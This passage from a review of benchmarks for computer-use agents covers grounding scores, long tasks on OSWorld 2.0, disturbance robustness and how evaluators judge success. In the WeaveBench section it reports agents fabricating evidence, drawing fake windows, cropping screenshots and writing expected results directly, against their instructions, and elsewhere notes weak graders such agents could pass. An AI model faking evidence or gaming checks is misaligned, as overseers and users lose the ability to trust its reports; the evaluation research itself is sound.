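Scores also depend on which actions the agent can use. Lu and colleagues trained LatentLearner-9B, a small model, on these tasks with a new screenshot after every movement, press and release. When they instead trained it to send each click or drag as a single command, its average over the six tasks fell from 50.0% to 19.6%. An agent that sends a drag as one command sees no result until the drag is over, which is also a problem when a slider's value appears only as the handle moves. A low score on a benchmark that offers only complete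 drags may therefore reflect the agent's inability to see the screen during a drag rather than poor control.

Further training by trial and reward raised the small model to 92.0% on Drag with a moving view. This shows that screenshots contain enough information to solve the task, but it doesn't make the model a better agent in general, since it had practised this very task.

### Recognising what an action did

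An agent that looks at the result of an action also has to understand it. Pillai and colleagues tested this with 1,550 pairs of screenshots, taken just before and after a recorded action. Models had to identify the kind of action and its details, such as the keys pressed. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with an average F1 score of 0.80 across five kinds of action. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications.) It scored 0.96 on clicks, 0.75 on drags and 0.66 on keyboard commands, and it named the exact keys for only 46.4% of the commands.

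In a second task, models put three shuffled screenshots of the same job in order, and the best result was 65.1%. Some sets also included an unrelated screenshot. Claude Opus 4.8 spotted up to 97.1% of these, so telling one job from another was much easier than working out the order of events.

Both models score above 80% on OSWorld-Verified, so these weaknesses evidently don't stop them from finishing most of its tasks. One likely reason is that a working agent knows which action it just took, while a model in this test has to infer it. The test is probably more relevant to programs that review another agent's work and to agents that return to a screen someone else has changed.

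Knowing interface conventions is a related skill. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 3,483 multiple-choice and yes/no questions about 292 applications on six platforms. The questions cover things like what an icon does, whether a button is disabled, and whether a task is finished. When a question is about a particular control, a box or dot marks it on the screenshot, so the model doesn't have to find it.

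Models were generally accurate about what individual controls do, but weaker at tracking the state of the system, choosing the right type of interaction and judging whether a task was complete. Shi and colleagues report that many models confused clicks with other actions, which fits the results for drags and keyboard commands on Desktop-Delta Bench. A grounding test would not detect this confusion, because a model can locate the right file and still choose a single click when opening it takes a double click.

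### Where ScreenSpot-Pro stands

ScreenSpot-Pro, the grounding test on professional software, was once extremely hard. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports scores of 0.8% for GPT-4o and 72.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 93.17%, according to *GroundAnything* (2026) and *GroundingPI* (2026). The best interface-specific model in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) scored 79.1%. Astra misses about 108 of the 1,581 targets, so the test has little room left to separate the leading models, though it still separates smaller ones.

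The scores also depend on whether the model can zoom in. *MHVF* (2026) lists results for one small model, OS-Atlas-7B, that range from 31.0% to 49.7% depending on how the software around it narrows down the image. In the same list, GPT-5.5 reaches 87.9% with step-by-step cropping. If some models in a ranking see the image once and others zoom in repeatedly, the ranking reflects differences in method as well as differences between models.

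An average score can hide where on the screen a model fails. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) mapped the parts of the screen where Qwen3-VL-8B is least reliable, and the model's ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy was lower there for every type of application. Other tests leave out some kinds of mistakes. OSWorld-G, another grounding test, has 54 requests for something that isn't on the screen, but the refined version that *GroundCascade* (2026) uses drops them, so it doesn't penalize a model that always clicks on something.

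### Does good grounding predict success?

Wang and colleagues concluded from MMBench-GUI that precise visual grounding is "the critical determinant of performance", and recommended systems with a separate grounding module. FineState-Bench partly supports this. When Ji and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a written description of the target, its score for exact settings on desktop screens rose only from 0.7% to 0.8%. A box around the target raised it to 13.1%. But the box came from another call to the same model, so part of the problem was how the test had asked for the answer.

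In recent studies of failed attempts, however, grounding errors account for a minority of failures. Among the 122 genuine failures that Dong and colleagues found in their audit, errors in planning and in checking results outnumbered errors in carrying out actions, a category that includes grounding. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes 11.9% of its best agent's failures to visual grounding, 37% to gaps in knowledge and planning, and 30.4% to stopping too early.

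Better models could explain the change. Suppose a task takes 15 clicks and any missed click fails it. An agent that hits 90% of its targets would avoid a miss in 21% of such tasks, while one that hits 99% would do so in 86%. Once clicks are that reliable, most of the remaining failures must have other causes. Real agents can recover from many misses, so the true effect is smaller.

Harder tasks are a less convincing explanation, at least for these studies, because most of MMBench-GUI's live tasks came from older suites such as OSWorld and WebArena, and more than half of the audited attempts came from those two. But newer models can't be the whole explanation, because 93 of the 150 audited attempts were by web agents from a collection published in 2025. Some of those agents may have picked numbered items from a page description, which would let them choose the wrong button but not miss the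 right one by a few pixels.

The studies also define grounding differently. Dong and colleagues count both wrong coordinates and the wrong control as grounding errors. *OSReward* (2026) treats inaccurate coordinates as action errors, separate from misread screens. *Fara-1.5* (2026) distinguishes missing the target from referring to an element that isn't there. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), grounding includes matching a user's description to the right item on a website. Errors in that matching account for 90.2% of failures in its ordinary computer-use setting, and more accurate clicking would not fix them.

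Both sides may be right, because Wang and colleagues studied what separates better agents from worse ones, while the audits examined why attempts fail. If all agents plan about equally badly, planning will cause most failures, but grounding will still determine how the agents rank.

A low grounding score seems to predict failure better than a high one predicts success. An agent that can't click small buttons accurately will complete few tasks in professional software. But Astra, which finds 93% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, completed only half of OS-Omni's macOS tasks and a third of its iOS tasks.

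A more direct test would run the same agent on the same live tasks twice. In the second run, the agent would name the control it wanted, and a helper program would move each click to the middle of that control, using positions from the accessibility tree. The difference in success rate would measure how much inaccurate clicking hurts the agent's performance. It wouldn't include failures caused by choosing the wrong control, since avoiding those requires a better understanding of the task or the interface.

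## Long tasks, changing conditions and disturbances

An agent that clicks accurately can still fail a long task because it forgets a rule it read earlier or misses a message that arrives halfway through. Older benchmarks rarely test for either failure because their tasks are short and their screens mostly static.

### What makes a task long

A task's horizon is its length, measured either in steps or in the time a skilled person needs. Step counts depend heavily on the harness. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190.5 steps per task when it sent one action at a time, but 103 when it could send several together. Human time is therefore a better measure for comparing tasks, though it's usually an estimate.

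Neither measure captures whether the steps depend on one another. Renaming fifty files and filing one expense claim might each take a person half an hour. But a mistake in renaming one file doesn't affect the others, the agent only has to remember the naming rule, and a short script can do the whole batch. For the expense claim, the agent has to fill in one form with the amount from a receipt, the account code from a policy document and the employee number from an old claim. If it misreads the policy, every line may be wrong.

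All-or-nothing scoring can hide this difference. An agent that gets each renaming right 99% of the time will get all fifty right in only about 61% of attempts. A low completion rate on long tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent loses track of things, unless the steps depend on each other. One way to check is to find the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. For the renaming job, that chain is one or two steps long, however many files there are.

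### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, was released in June 2026. It has 108 tasks, each chosen because it is difficult due to steps that depend on each other, rather than repetition or a string of unrelated jobs. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. The times for OSWorld 2.0 are rough because two annotators gave a range for each task, such as 2–5 hours, and Yuan and colleagues combined the midpoints.

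The agent works on a Linux desktop with programs such as LibreOffice, FreeCAD and the video editor Shotcut. It also uses 31 self-hosted websites that imitate email, team chat, banking and other services. Most have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, so that the agent doesn't look for the real site after closing a tab.

Each task starts in the middle of somebody's work. The files, messages and account records belong to one consistent user profile, so a date or amount in an email matches the one in the bank records. In ten tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. In six, the agent needs to ask the user something. A language model plays the user and answers only from the facts the task's makers gave it.

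A small team of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials, manuals and practice. Only a few tasks came from interviews with people who do the work. The files are mostly real or adapted from real ones, but the tasks may miss habits and shortcuts that only someone in the job would know. Two people completed each task before release, which is good evidence that the tasks are possible. But the main results don't include a human success rate to compare with the human scores on OS-Omni.

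### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user wants to be reimbursed for registration, flights and accommodation after attending the NeurIPS conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The expense policy is open in a word processor, and the user's email, bank and claims website are open in browser tabs.

In the attempt that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent began with the policy, which gives a code for each type of expense (10120 for conference airfare, for example). It then looked for receipts in the inbox. From one Airbnb receipt, it needed the total of $2,353.99, which is listed after the $1,846.00 charge for four nights, a service fee and taxes. The employee number and cost centre weren't in any email, so at step 139 the agent opened an earlier claim to find them. At step 249, it filtered the bank records for travel and compared four charges with the receipts. It wrote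 a Python script to put the evidence into three documents, filled in five expense lines, and submitted the claim at step 492.

The task also has a new email that changes the claim partway through and an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

The finished claim earned 0.76 of the available points. It lost the rest because of errors in the location for the daily allowance and a few missing images in the attachments. Most of the work was right, but a finance office might well have sent the claim back.

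### First results and failures

Yuan and colleagues gave each agent screenshots and a limit of 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, meeting every requirement on 20.6% of tasks and earning an average of 54.8% of the points. It cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per task and earned almost as many points (49.5%), but it fully completed only 13.0% of tasks.

The table shows full completion by the time a skilled person needs, for GPT-5.5 and for Opus 4.7, an earlier model.

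| Human time (minutes) | Tasks | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 25 | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| 45–90 | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 90–137 | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 137–163 | 21 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 163–360 | 17 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each row has so few tasks that one success changes the score by four to six points. But across the two groups with the longest tasks, each model completed only one of nearly forty, which is hard to explain by chance.

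The risk of failure per minute is not the same for all tasks, however. The leading agents complete about 80% of tasks on the original OSWorld, where the median is two minutes. If the risk were constant, they would complete about 11% of twenty-minute tasks and practically no two-hour ones. Yet both models completed four of the 24 tasks in the 90–137 minute group, so some long tasks must be fairly easy for agents. Short tasks can also be hard. Of those that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% had an average partial score below 0.3 across five models. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to tasks that need quick reactions or a close look at an image or video, which people find easy. They contrast this with software tasks, where the evaluator METR found that agents' success depends mainly on how long the work takes a person.

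GPT-5.5 stopped with important work unfinished or unchecked in 83.3% of its attempts, and Opus 4.7 did so in 79.6%. Agents also spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the main problems are lost information and missing checks, not basic skill with the interface. This may slightly understate the agents' trouble with the interface. They also found that Opus 4.7 had difficulty reading the screen or locating things on it in 46.3% of its attempts, although they don't measure how often this caused the failure.

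A purchase-order task illustrates how agents lose information. A manager posts budget rules in a team chat. While the agent works, one message makes an exception for one item, and a later message raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that arrived late. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have kept.

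Yuan and colleagues list changing conditions among the agents' main weaknesses, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks with incoming messages, more than twice their rate over the whole set, but their partial scores on those tasks were three or four points below their averages. Ten tasks are too few to show whether incoming messages make tasks harder for the agents, and these ten also differ from the rest in other ways. A better test would run each task twice, once with the messages arriving midway and once with all of them present from the start.

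In another six tasks, the screen keeps changing between the screenshot and the click. GPT-5.5 completed three of them, but in one, Chrome's dinosaur game, it used a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. That success isn't evidence that it can react in time by looking at screenshots.

### What the later scores measure

In its September announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The results table labels this a partial score, and according to a footnote, the test used a subset of tasks that work without internet access. The closest earlier figure is therefore Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Comparing the new score with 20.6% instead would make it look like a more than threefold improvement in three months.

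Even that comparison is approximate, because Astra's score comes from the benchmark's 8 August release. Yuan and colleagues advise comparing results only within one release, since a corrected task or an updated website can change scores. OpenAI doesn't report Astra's full-completion rate.

Other trackers list both numbers for some systems. The table uses data from Steel and from *Computer Use*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark.

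| System | Full completion (%) | Partial score (%) | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | Yuan and colleagues, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | 77.7 | Snorkel AI, best entry |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Steel, modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 28.3 | 73.0 | Steel, reported by its maker |
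| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6 | OpenAI, August release, offline subset |

Simular Sai has a partial score close to Astra's and completes 28.3% of tasks. Opus 5, in an entry at a lower effort setting, has a partial score of 73.1% and completes 33.3%. Astra's full-completion rate might therefore be around 30%, but this is only a guess, because the task sets differ and systems with similar partial scores can have very different full-completion rates. Muse Spark, for example, has a lower partial score than Sai but completes about 11 percentage points more of the tasks. Epoch AI avoids this confusion by charting full completion and reporting the partial score alongside it.

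Agents have clearly improved since June, but it's hard to tell by how much. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at its maximum effort setting, with full completion rates of 44.33% and 31.43%. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so the two runs probably didn't each cover the full set. Full completion has risen by at least half if the lower entry is the fair comparison, and has more than doubled if the higher one is.

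The step limit also affects how agents compare. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Opus 4.7 a partial score of 20.3% with 150 steps, compared with 49.1% when Yuan and colleagues allowed 500. GPT-5.5, which sends several actions in each step, scored 46.7% with 150. GPT-5.5 therefore looks far better than Opus 4.7 at long tasks in the shorter test, but about equal to it in the longer one.

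### Several applications or simply more steps

Long tasks usually involve several programs, so a low score could come from either the task's length or the switching between programs. *WindowsWorld* includes a comparison that separates the two.

Most of the suite's 181 tasks need several programs. The tasks use 17 Windows applications, including Excel, Word, Thunderbird and VS Code. A language model wrote them for 16 invented workers, such as an accountant and a software engineer, and people reviewed the tasks. The four levels are work in a single program, a fixed sequence across programs, work across programs that depends on a condition, and impossible requests that the agent should decline. An expert needs at least 9.67 actions on average at the first level and 27.81 at the third, so these tasks are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0.

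Gemini 3 Flash did best when it had both a screenshot and the accessibility tree. It met 50.32% of the intermediate checks but completed only about a fifth of the tasks. Its completion rate fell from 35.9% at the first level to 17.5% at the second and 14.0% at the third.

*WindowsWorld* compares tasks in one program (first level) and tasks in several (second level) that need about the same number of actions, 10.92 and 11.26 on average. Agents completed 46.15% of the first-level tasks and 14.29% of the second-level ones. The step limits can't explain the drop, because agents were allowed 25 steps on second-level tasks and only 15 on first-level ones. This is fairly good evidence that moving between programs is hard in itself, but the sample is small, with only 39 first-level tasks in total, and tasks with equally many steps can still differ in other ways.

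The absolute scores are less trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of the tasks from screenshots alone, not even those in a single program, which suggests that the model worked badly with the harness. All the models date from late 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

### Disturbances that leave the task unchanged

Robustness to disturbance is an agent's ability to keep performing well when something irrelevant to the task, such as a cookie banner, gets in its way. The disturbance changes neither the request nor the correct result. Coping with changing conditions is a different ability, because a change such as a message that lowers the budget alters what the agent should do.

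*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on Android phones, each in a clean and a disturbed version. The disturbances were of 42 kinds, in four groups. The table shows the share of its clean score that the average agent lost on the disturbed versions.

| Group | What interferes | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Overlays, enlarged text, a rotated screen | 16.0 |
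| Behavioural | Controls that respond in unexpected ways | 23.1 |
| Logical | Misleading or contradictory labels and content | 26.7 |
| Temporal | Delays and interruptions, such as a phone call | 35.3 |

All seven agents did worse with disturbances. The best web agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the WebVoyager agent fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Two phone agents running on GPT-5.5 each completed 14 of the 35 phone tasks in the clean versions, but with disturbances one completed nine and the other three. A clean score evidently can't predict how well an agent copes with disturbances, even when the model is the same.

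These losses probably understate what a user would notice, because Wu and colleagues counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, while someone who asks an agent to book a flight gets one attempt. If a disturbance lowers an agent's chance of success on a single attempt from 60% to 40%, the loss is one third. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from about 94% to 78%, a loss of one sixth.

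Disturbances also made agents less safe. Claude's computer-use agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of attempts without disturbances but only 78.6% with them, and the weaker phone agent fell from 100% to 54.3%. Even when agents succeeded both with and without disturbances, they took quite different steps. Converting one record of actions into the other took edits equal to 81% of the clean record's length on average. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation, since an agent rarely takes exactly the same steps twice. Comparing two clean runs would show how much.

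Every task in *RealGUINoise* is limited to ten steps, so the results don't show how disturbances affect a job as long as the expense claim. An agent that loses its place after a phone call might recover easily in a short task but forget an important detail in a long one.

*SMAN-BENCH* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded phone screens instead of live apps. Its ordinary tasks come from 49 popular apps, and another 100 "noisy" tasks come from 20 apps full of advertisements, pop-ups, login requests and update notices. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 39.0% of the ordinary tasks and 15.5% of the noisy ones.

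The noise may not explain the whole drop, because the noisy tasks also use different apps and are longer, at 12.74 steps on average. Length may matter less than it seems, since the model scored 39.0% on both the shorter and the longer ordinary tasks (5.62 and 8.21 steps). But the different apps could still explain part of the drop.

A more controlled experiment inserted one advertisement into each of 2,504 existing recordings. The share of correct actions fell from 46.9% to 43.9% for one small model and from 48.6% to 45.1% for another. On the screens with the advertisement, the models chose the correct action only 17.4% and 21.7% of the time. The overall loss is small partly because, in a recording, the agent sees the correct next screen whatever it does. On a real phone, a tap on the advertisement could open another app, and the agent would have to find its way back.

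### Vague requests and simulated users

Requests can also be incomplete. Xu and colleagues wrote 100 vague phone requests by removing details from full ones. For example, a user says they want to buy a MacBook but leaves out the memory, the chip and the colour. The agent can ask for the missing details and receive a prepared answer.

Agents did better with the vague requests than with the full ones. Within one agent framework, GPT-4o's share of correct actions rose from 31.9% to 33.9%, and Qwen-VL-Max's rose from 39.3% to 48.5%. This is probably because the prepared answers are tied to particular screens, so the agent gets each detail when it needs it. The result suggests that step-by-step help is useful, but it's weak evidence that agents can handle vague requests from real users, who seldom provide details at the right moment.

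OSWorld 2.0 leaves more of the work to the agent. In a visa task, the financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. The agent has to notice the shortfall by itself and ask for a new certificate. Opus 4.7 did this and submitted the application correctly. In weaker attempts, agents submitted it without the evidence.

The simulated user must also be reliable, because one that volunteers too much would give the answer away. Yuan and colleagues had people check the simulator's replies in 20 situations for each of 20 tasks. These reviewers judged every reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the benchmark, to be reasonable. A benchmark should also penalize questions on tasks where everything is clear. Otherwise an agent could do well by asking about everything, which would annoy its users.

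### When a disturbance makes a task unfair

Adding noise can make a task impossible. If a pop-up covers the only Submit button and can't be closed, every agent will fail, and the failures won't show that the agents are fragile. The pop-up would add irrelevant difficulty in Messick's sense.

Wu and colleagues ran a pilot study in which people attempted a sample of the disturbed tasks, covering all four groups, and finished every one within ten steps. Most of the tasks are therefore likely to be fair, but the study doesn't establish that all of them are. Under some disturbances, including incoming calls and pages embedded in frames, agents failed every task they had completed without the disturbance. Those disturbances need the most careful human check, because agents would also fail if the disturbance made the task impossible.

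A step limit can also be unfair. Suppose an agent needs nine steps for a task without disturbances and two more to close a pop-up. With a limit of ten, it fails even though it dealt with the pop-up correctly. The benchmark could raise the limit for the disturbed version by at least the number of extra steps people needed.

In a more thorough check, people who didn't write the tasks would attempt them, with different people doing the clean and disturbed versions of each task so that nobody has practised. The benchmark would then report the drop in success rate for both people and agents. If people fall from 95% to 93% while agents fall from 85% to 65%, the disturbance is fair and the agents are fragile. If people also fall by 20 points, the disturbed task is just harder.

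Human success doesn't always show that a task is a fair test of agents, because people can watch the screen continuously and most agents can't. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up on a booking site keeps moving, so the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Yuan and colleagues consider some tasks of this kind structurally impossible for agents that see only separate screenshots, although Opus 4.7 got past this pop-up. The task is a fair test for someone choosing an agent, since real pop-ups move. It is less fair as a comparison of models, because a harness with faster screenshots might solve the problem without a change to the model.

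A benchmark should also score disturbed tasks separately from clean ones. A user might get a phone call during one task in a hundred, but averaging the clean and disturbed versions would weight the score as if calls came during half of all tasks.

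## Deciding whether a task was done

Benchmarks use four main methods, often in combination, to decide whether an agent completed a task. A final-state check examines the files, records and settings that the agent leaves behind. Answer matching compares the agent's reply with a reference answer. A model acting as judge uses screenshots or other evidence to decide whether the agent succeeded. Scoring by intermediate goals divides the task into smaller results and checks each one, usually with a model's help.

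Four hard cases show the weaknesses of each method. In the first, a document looks right on the screen but the agent never saved it. In the second, the agent gives a correct answer in a form nobody expected. The third is OS-Omni's duplicate bank transfer. In the fourth, the task asks for a screenshot as evidence and the agent draws a fake one.

| Case | Final-state check | Answer matching | Model judging screenshots | Intermediate goals |
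|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsaved document | Fails it, if the check reads the file | Doesn't apply | May pass it | Fail it only if saving is a goal |
| Unexpected form of answer | Doesn't apply, unless the agent must store the answer | May reject it | Usually accepts it | Depends on who judges the goal |
| Duplicate transfer | Fails it, if the check counts transfers | Doesn't apply | May miss the repetition | May count the goal as met |
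| Fake screenshot | Passes it, if the check only looks for a file | Doesn't apply | May pass a good fake | Depends on whether the judge sees how the agent made it |

A final-state check can catch the duplicate transfer only if the person who writes it anticipates this mistake. A check that looks for a transfer of the right amount to the right person will find one and pass the agent. Checking that the account has the expected balance is safer, because any extra payment changes the balance.

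### Successes marked as failures

In their July 2026 audit, Dong and colleagues measured how often benchmarks reject good work. They sampled 158 public attempts with a score of zero, used eight to calibrate their labelling guide, and audited the other 150. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every attempt without seeing the other's labels. Each model classed every zero as a genuine failure by the agent, an error by the evaluator, a broken task, or unclear.

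Two groups of people then independently labelled all 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 of those on which they agreed. The human labels decided these 104 cases, with a majority vote where the groups differed. For the other 46 attempts, the audit used the label both models gave.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Wrong verdicts (%) | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Genuine failures | Unclear |
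|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 17.5 | 8 | 2 | 47 | 0 |
| WebArena (web) | 23 | 21.7 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 13.0 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open-web questions) | 23 | 21.7 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 15.3 | 16 | 7 | 122 | 5 |

The overall error rate was 15.3%, with 10.7 percentage points from evaluator errors and 4.7 from broken tasks. WebArena's errors came from answer matching. In one case, its evaluator failed an agent that had correctly identified the five posts recommending a single book. OSWorld's state checks rejected valid solutions that their makers hadn't foreseen. One broken OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

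The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, from 10.4% to 22.0%, and WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The raters also differed. On the 104 attempts that all four labelled, Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one human group marked 20.2%. These attempts include every case on which the models disagreed, so raters would probably agree more on an ordinary sample.

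Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the audit's rates apply to its 40 failures. About four of those failures were really successes, and about two came from broken tasks. Crediting the successes and removing the broken tasks gives roughly 64 out of 98, or 65%. But Dong and colleagues audited only failures. If one in ten of the agent's 60 passes were really failures, the corrected rate would be about 59%, slightly below the original 60%. The audit therefore can't show whether benchmark scores are too low overall.

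It does describe the genuine failures in detail. Each one has a single label for the earliest mistake that made the attempt fail.

| Cause | Failures | Share (%) | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3 | Repeating an action that has no effect (36) |
| Planning and instructions | 43 | 35.2 | Repeating a failed plan (20) or breaking a stated requirement (18) |
| Carrying out actions | 17 | 13.9 | Choosing the wrong place or control (9) |
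| Cause ambiguous | 8 | 6.6 | |
| Other | 6 | 4.9 | |

One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag this kind of failure by looking for repeated actions and unchanged screens, though they haven't tested one. The other causes are less certain. The two models agreed well on whether a verdict was right (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately on why an attempt had failed (0.41).

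In the audit, the two models found 14 and 10 evaluator errors when they could see screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them. Such errors are therefore harder to find when a benchmark publishes only scores and text logs.

### Failures marked as successes

A model that judges from screenshots is more flexible about how a task is done and how an answer is worded, but it often passes failed work. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three benchmarks and compared several judges with the official evaluators. A model judging after one look at the evidence passed 15.4% of the officially failed attempts on AndroidWorld, 27.9% on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, a suite of scientific software. Checking programs that a model wrote for each task did about as badly, passing 16.9%, 25.9% and 21.7%.

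These figures treat the official verdict as correct. But OSWorld's evaluators sometimes reject valid work, so the judge was probably right in some of the cases counted as errors.

VeriCUA is a more careful judge. After the attempt ends, it explores the application, writes a list of requirements, and checks each one through the screen or with code. To catch an unsaved document, for example, it can check the screen for the text and read the file to see whether the edit was saved. If the evidence is inconclusive, it can abstain. On OSWorld, it reached a decision on 78% of attempts and agreed with the official verdict on 88.7% of those. The one-look judge decided every case and agreed on 73.4%. Part of VeriCUA's advantage comes from skipping unresolved cases, and a benchmark that used it would need people to decide those.

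Hand-written checking programs can be too lenient as well. *Veritas* (2026) audited the evaluators of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and confirmed by running them that 27 accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Of the 158 faults that remained after the audit checked its own findings, 91 made an evaluator too lenient and 29 made one too strict. One evaluator checked a data-analysis script for five text patterns, and a line of code that never runs could match all five. Another gave a score of zero to standard syntax for a common job scheduler.

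Only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam use graphical software as the main tool, so the proportions may differ for GUI suites. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same tendency on Terminal-Bench, a command-line suite. When the researchers reran the grader on saved output, 16 recorded passes became failures and no recorded failure became a pass.

Tests of an evaluator should include wrong solutions that look right as well as unusual solutions that are right. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes audits for both. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the evaluator checks only the stops along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. The benchmark checks results with programs where it can and uses models to judge things like the look of an edited image. Model judgements account for 11.53% of its total score and for no more than half of the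 score on any task.

### A judge that sees the whole attempt

Fake screenshots are a problem on WeaveBench, where tasks often require images as evidence. Li and colleagues therefore use a judge that can open the agent's files, view images and read the record of every action. The judge, GPT-5.5, starts a fresh session for each attempt.

It first splits each required item into three to eight clauses. For a screenshot of a monitoring program, the clauses might be that the window is real, that the list has at least 100 entries, and that the faulty entry is marked red. A satisfied clause counts as 1, a partly satisfied one as 0.5 and an unsatisfied one as 0, and the item's score is their average. If an essential clause fails, the item can score at most 0.40.

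The judge then scores the whole attempt from 0 to 1 on eight dimensions. They include efficiency, correct use of tools, genuine evidence and the correctness of the required items. The final score is

s = 0, if the judge finds clear evidence of a forbidden shortcut

s = min(P, D), otherwise

where P is the average of the eight dimensions and D is the score for the correctness of the items. An attempt passes if s is at least 0.8.

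The minimum rule stops good conduct from making up for a bad result. Suppose an agent scores 1.0 on seven dimensions but its items earn only 0.5 for correctness. P is then about 0.94, which would pass easily on its own, but the final score is 0.5 and the attempt fails.

Under the zero rule, a whole attempt scores zero if the agent took any of nine kinds of shortcut that Li and colleagues saw in pilot runs, even if the rest of the work was genuine. For example, agents drew fake windows with a graphics library, cropped one screenshot to pass it off as several, and wrote expected measurements straight into the results. The judge can apply the rule only if it quotes evidence from the record and is at least 85% confident.

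A simpler judge that saw only the finished items passed GPT-5.5 on 61 tasks (53.5%), while the full judge passed it on 38 (33.3%). For each of the three other GPT models in the comparison, the pass rate dropped by at least 10.3 percentage points. Cheating may not explain the whole drop, because the full judge also checks requirements that can be confirmed only from the record. Still, this is strong evidence against judging such tasks by their output alone. It matters less for a suite that reads an application's own records, since drawing a picture of a bank page doesn't change the bank's database.

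Agents fabricated evidence even though their instructions prohibited it. If they couldn't capture a screenshot, they could leave a note explaining why and lose the points for that item. But a skipped item will normally score below 0.6, and the rules then limit D to 0.7, so the attempt can't pass. An agent that fakes the image can still pass if it escapes detection. Li and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks make honest omission a scorable outcome.

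The judge also needs checking, because GPT-5.5 judges a ranking in which it competes. The 20-point drop suggests that its judging wasn't biased in its own favour, but it might still be better at recognising one model's shortcuts than another's. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by only two tasks in the main comparison, so a small bias could change the order.

People reviewed the scoring rules and some of the verdicts. The WeaveBench paper describes a manual audit of a sample in its main text but a co-author's spot check of every verdict in its appendix, and it gives no error rate for either. A better check would have people label genuine and faked attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts, then report how often the judge passed a fake or gave zero to honest work. Scoring the same attempts with a judge from another company would help reveal any bias toward particular models.

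### When the final screen isn't enough

Many phone apps don't let a benchmark inspect their records, so evaluators have to judge from what appeared on the screen. *ProBench*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of buying the cheapest wireless mouse. The last screen shows a mouse ready for purchase whether or not the agent compared prices.

ProBench has more than 200 tasks in 34 apps, including 68 that can't be judged from the final screen alone. For these, its software writes a short description of each tap, either by reading the button's label from the accessibility tree or by using a model to compare the screens before and after the tap. The evaluator then judges the task from these descriptions and the last screenshot. Its verdicts were correct for 96.0% of the tasks that depend only on the final screen. For the other tasks, they were correct 89.7% of the time with labels and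 94.1% with before-and-after comparisons, a difference of about three tasks.

Yang and colleagues treat sorting by price as a crucial step, but an agent that scrolled through every mouse and chose the cheapest would also have done what the user asked. In a mock shop, evaluators know all the prices and can check the purchase directly. Process scoring is useful for this task mainly because evaluators can't see a real shop's records.

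Sui and colleagues built an evaluator called GRADE for the live apps in AndroidDaily. For each task, people write down what the agent must do, how good any text or other output must be, and what the agent must not do. For example, an agent would fail if it made a payment when the user had asked only to preview it. A model goes through the attempt screen by screen, collects evidence, and compares it with the criteria.

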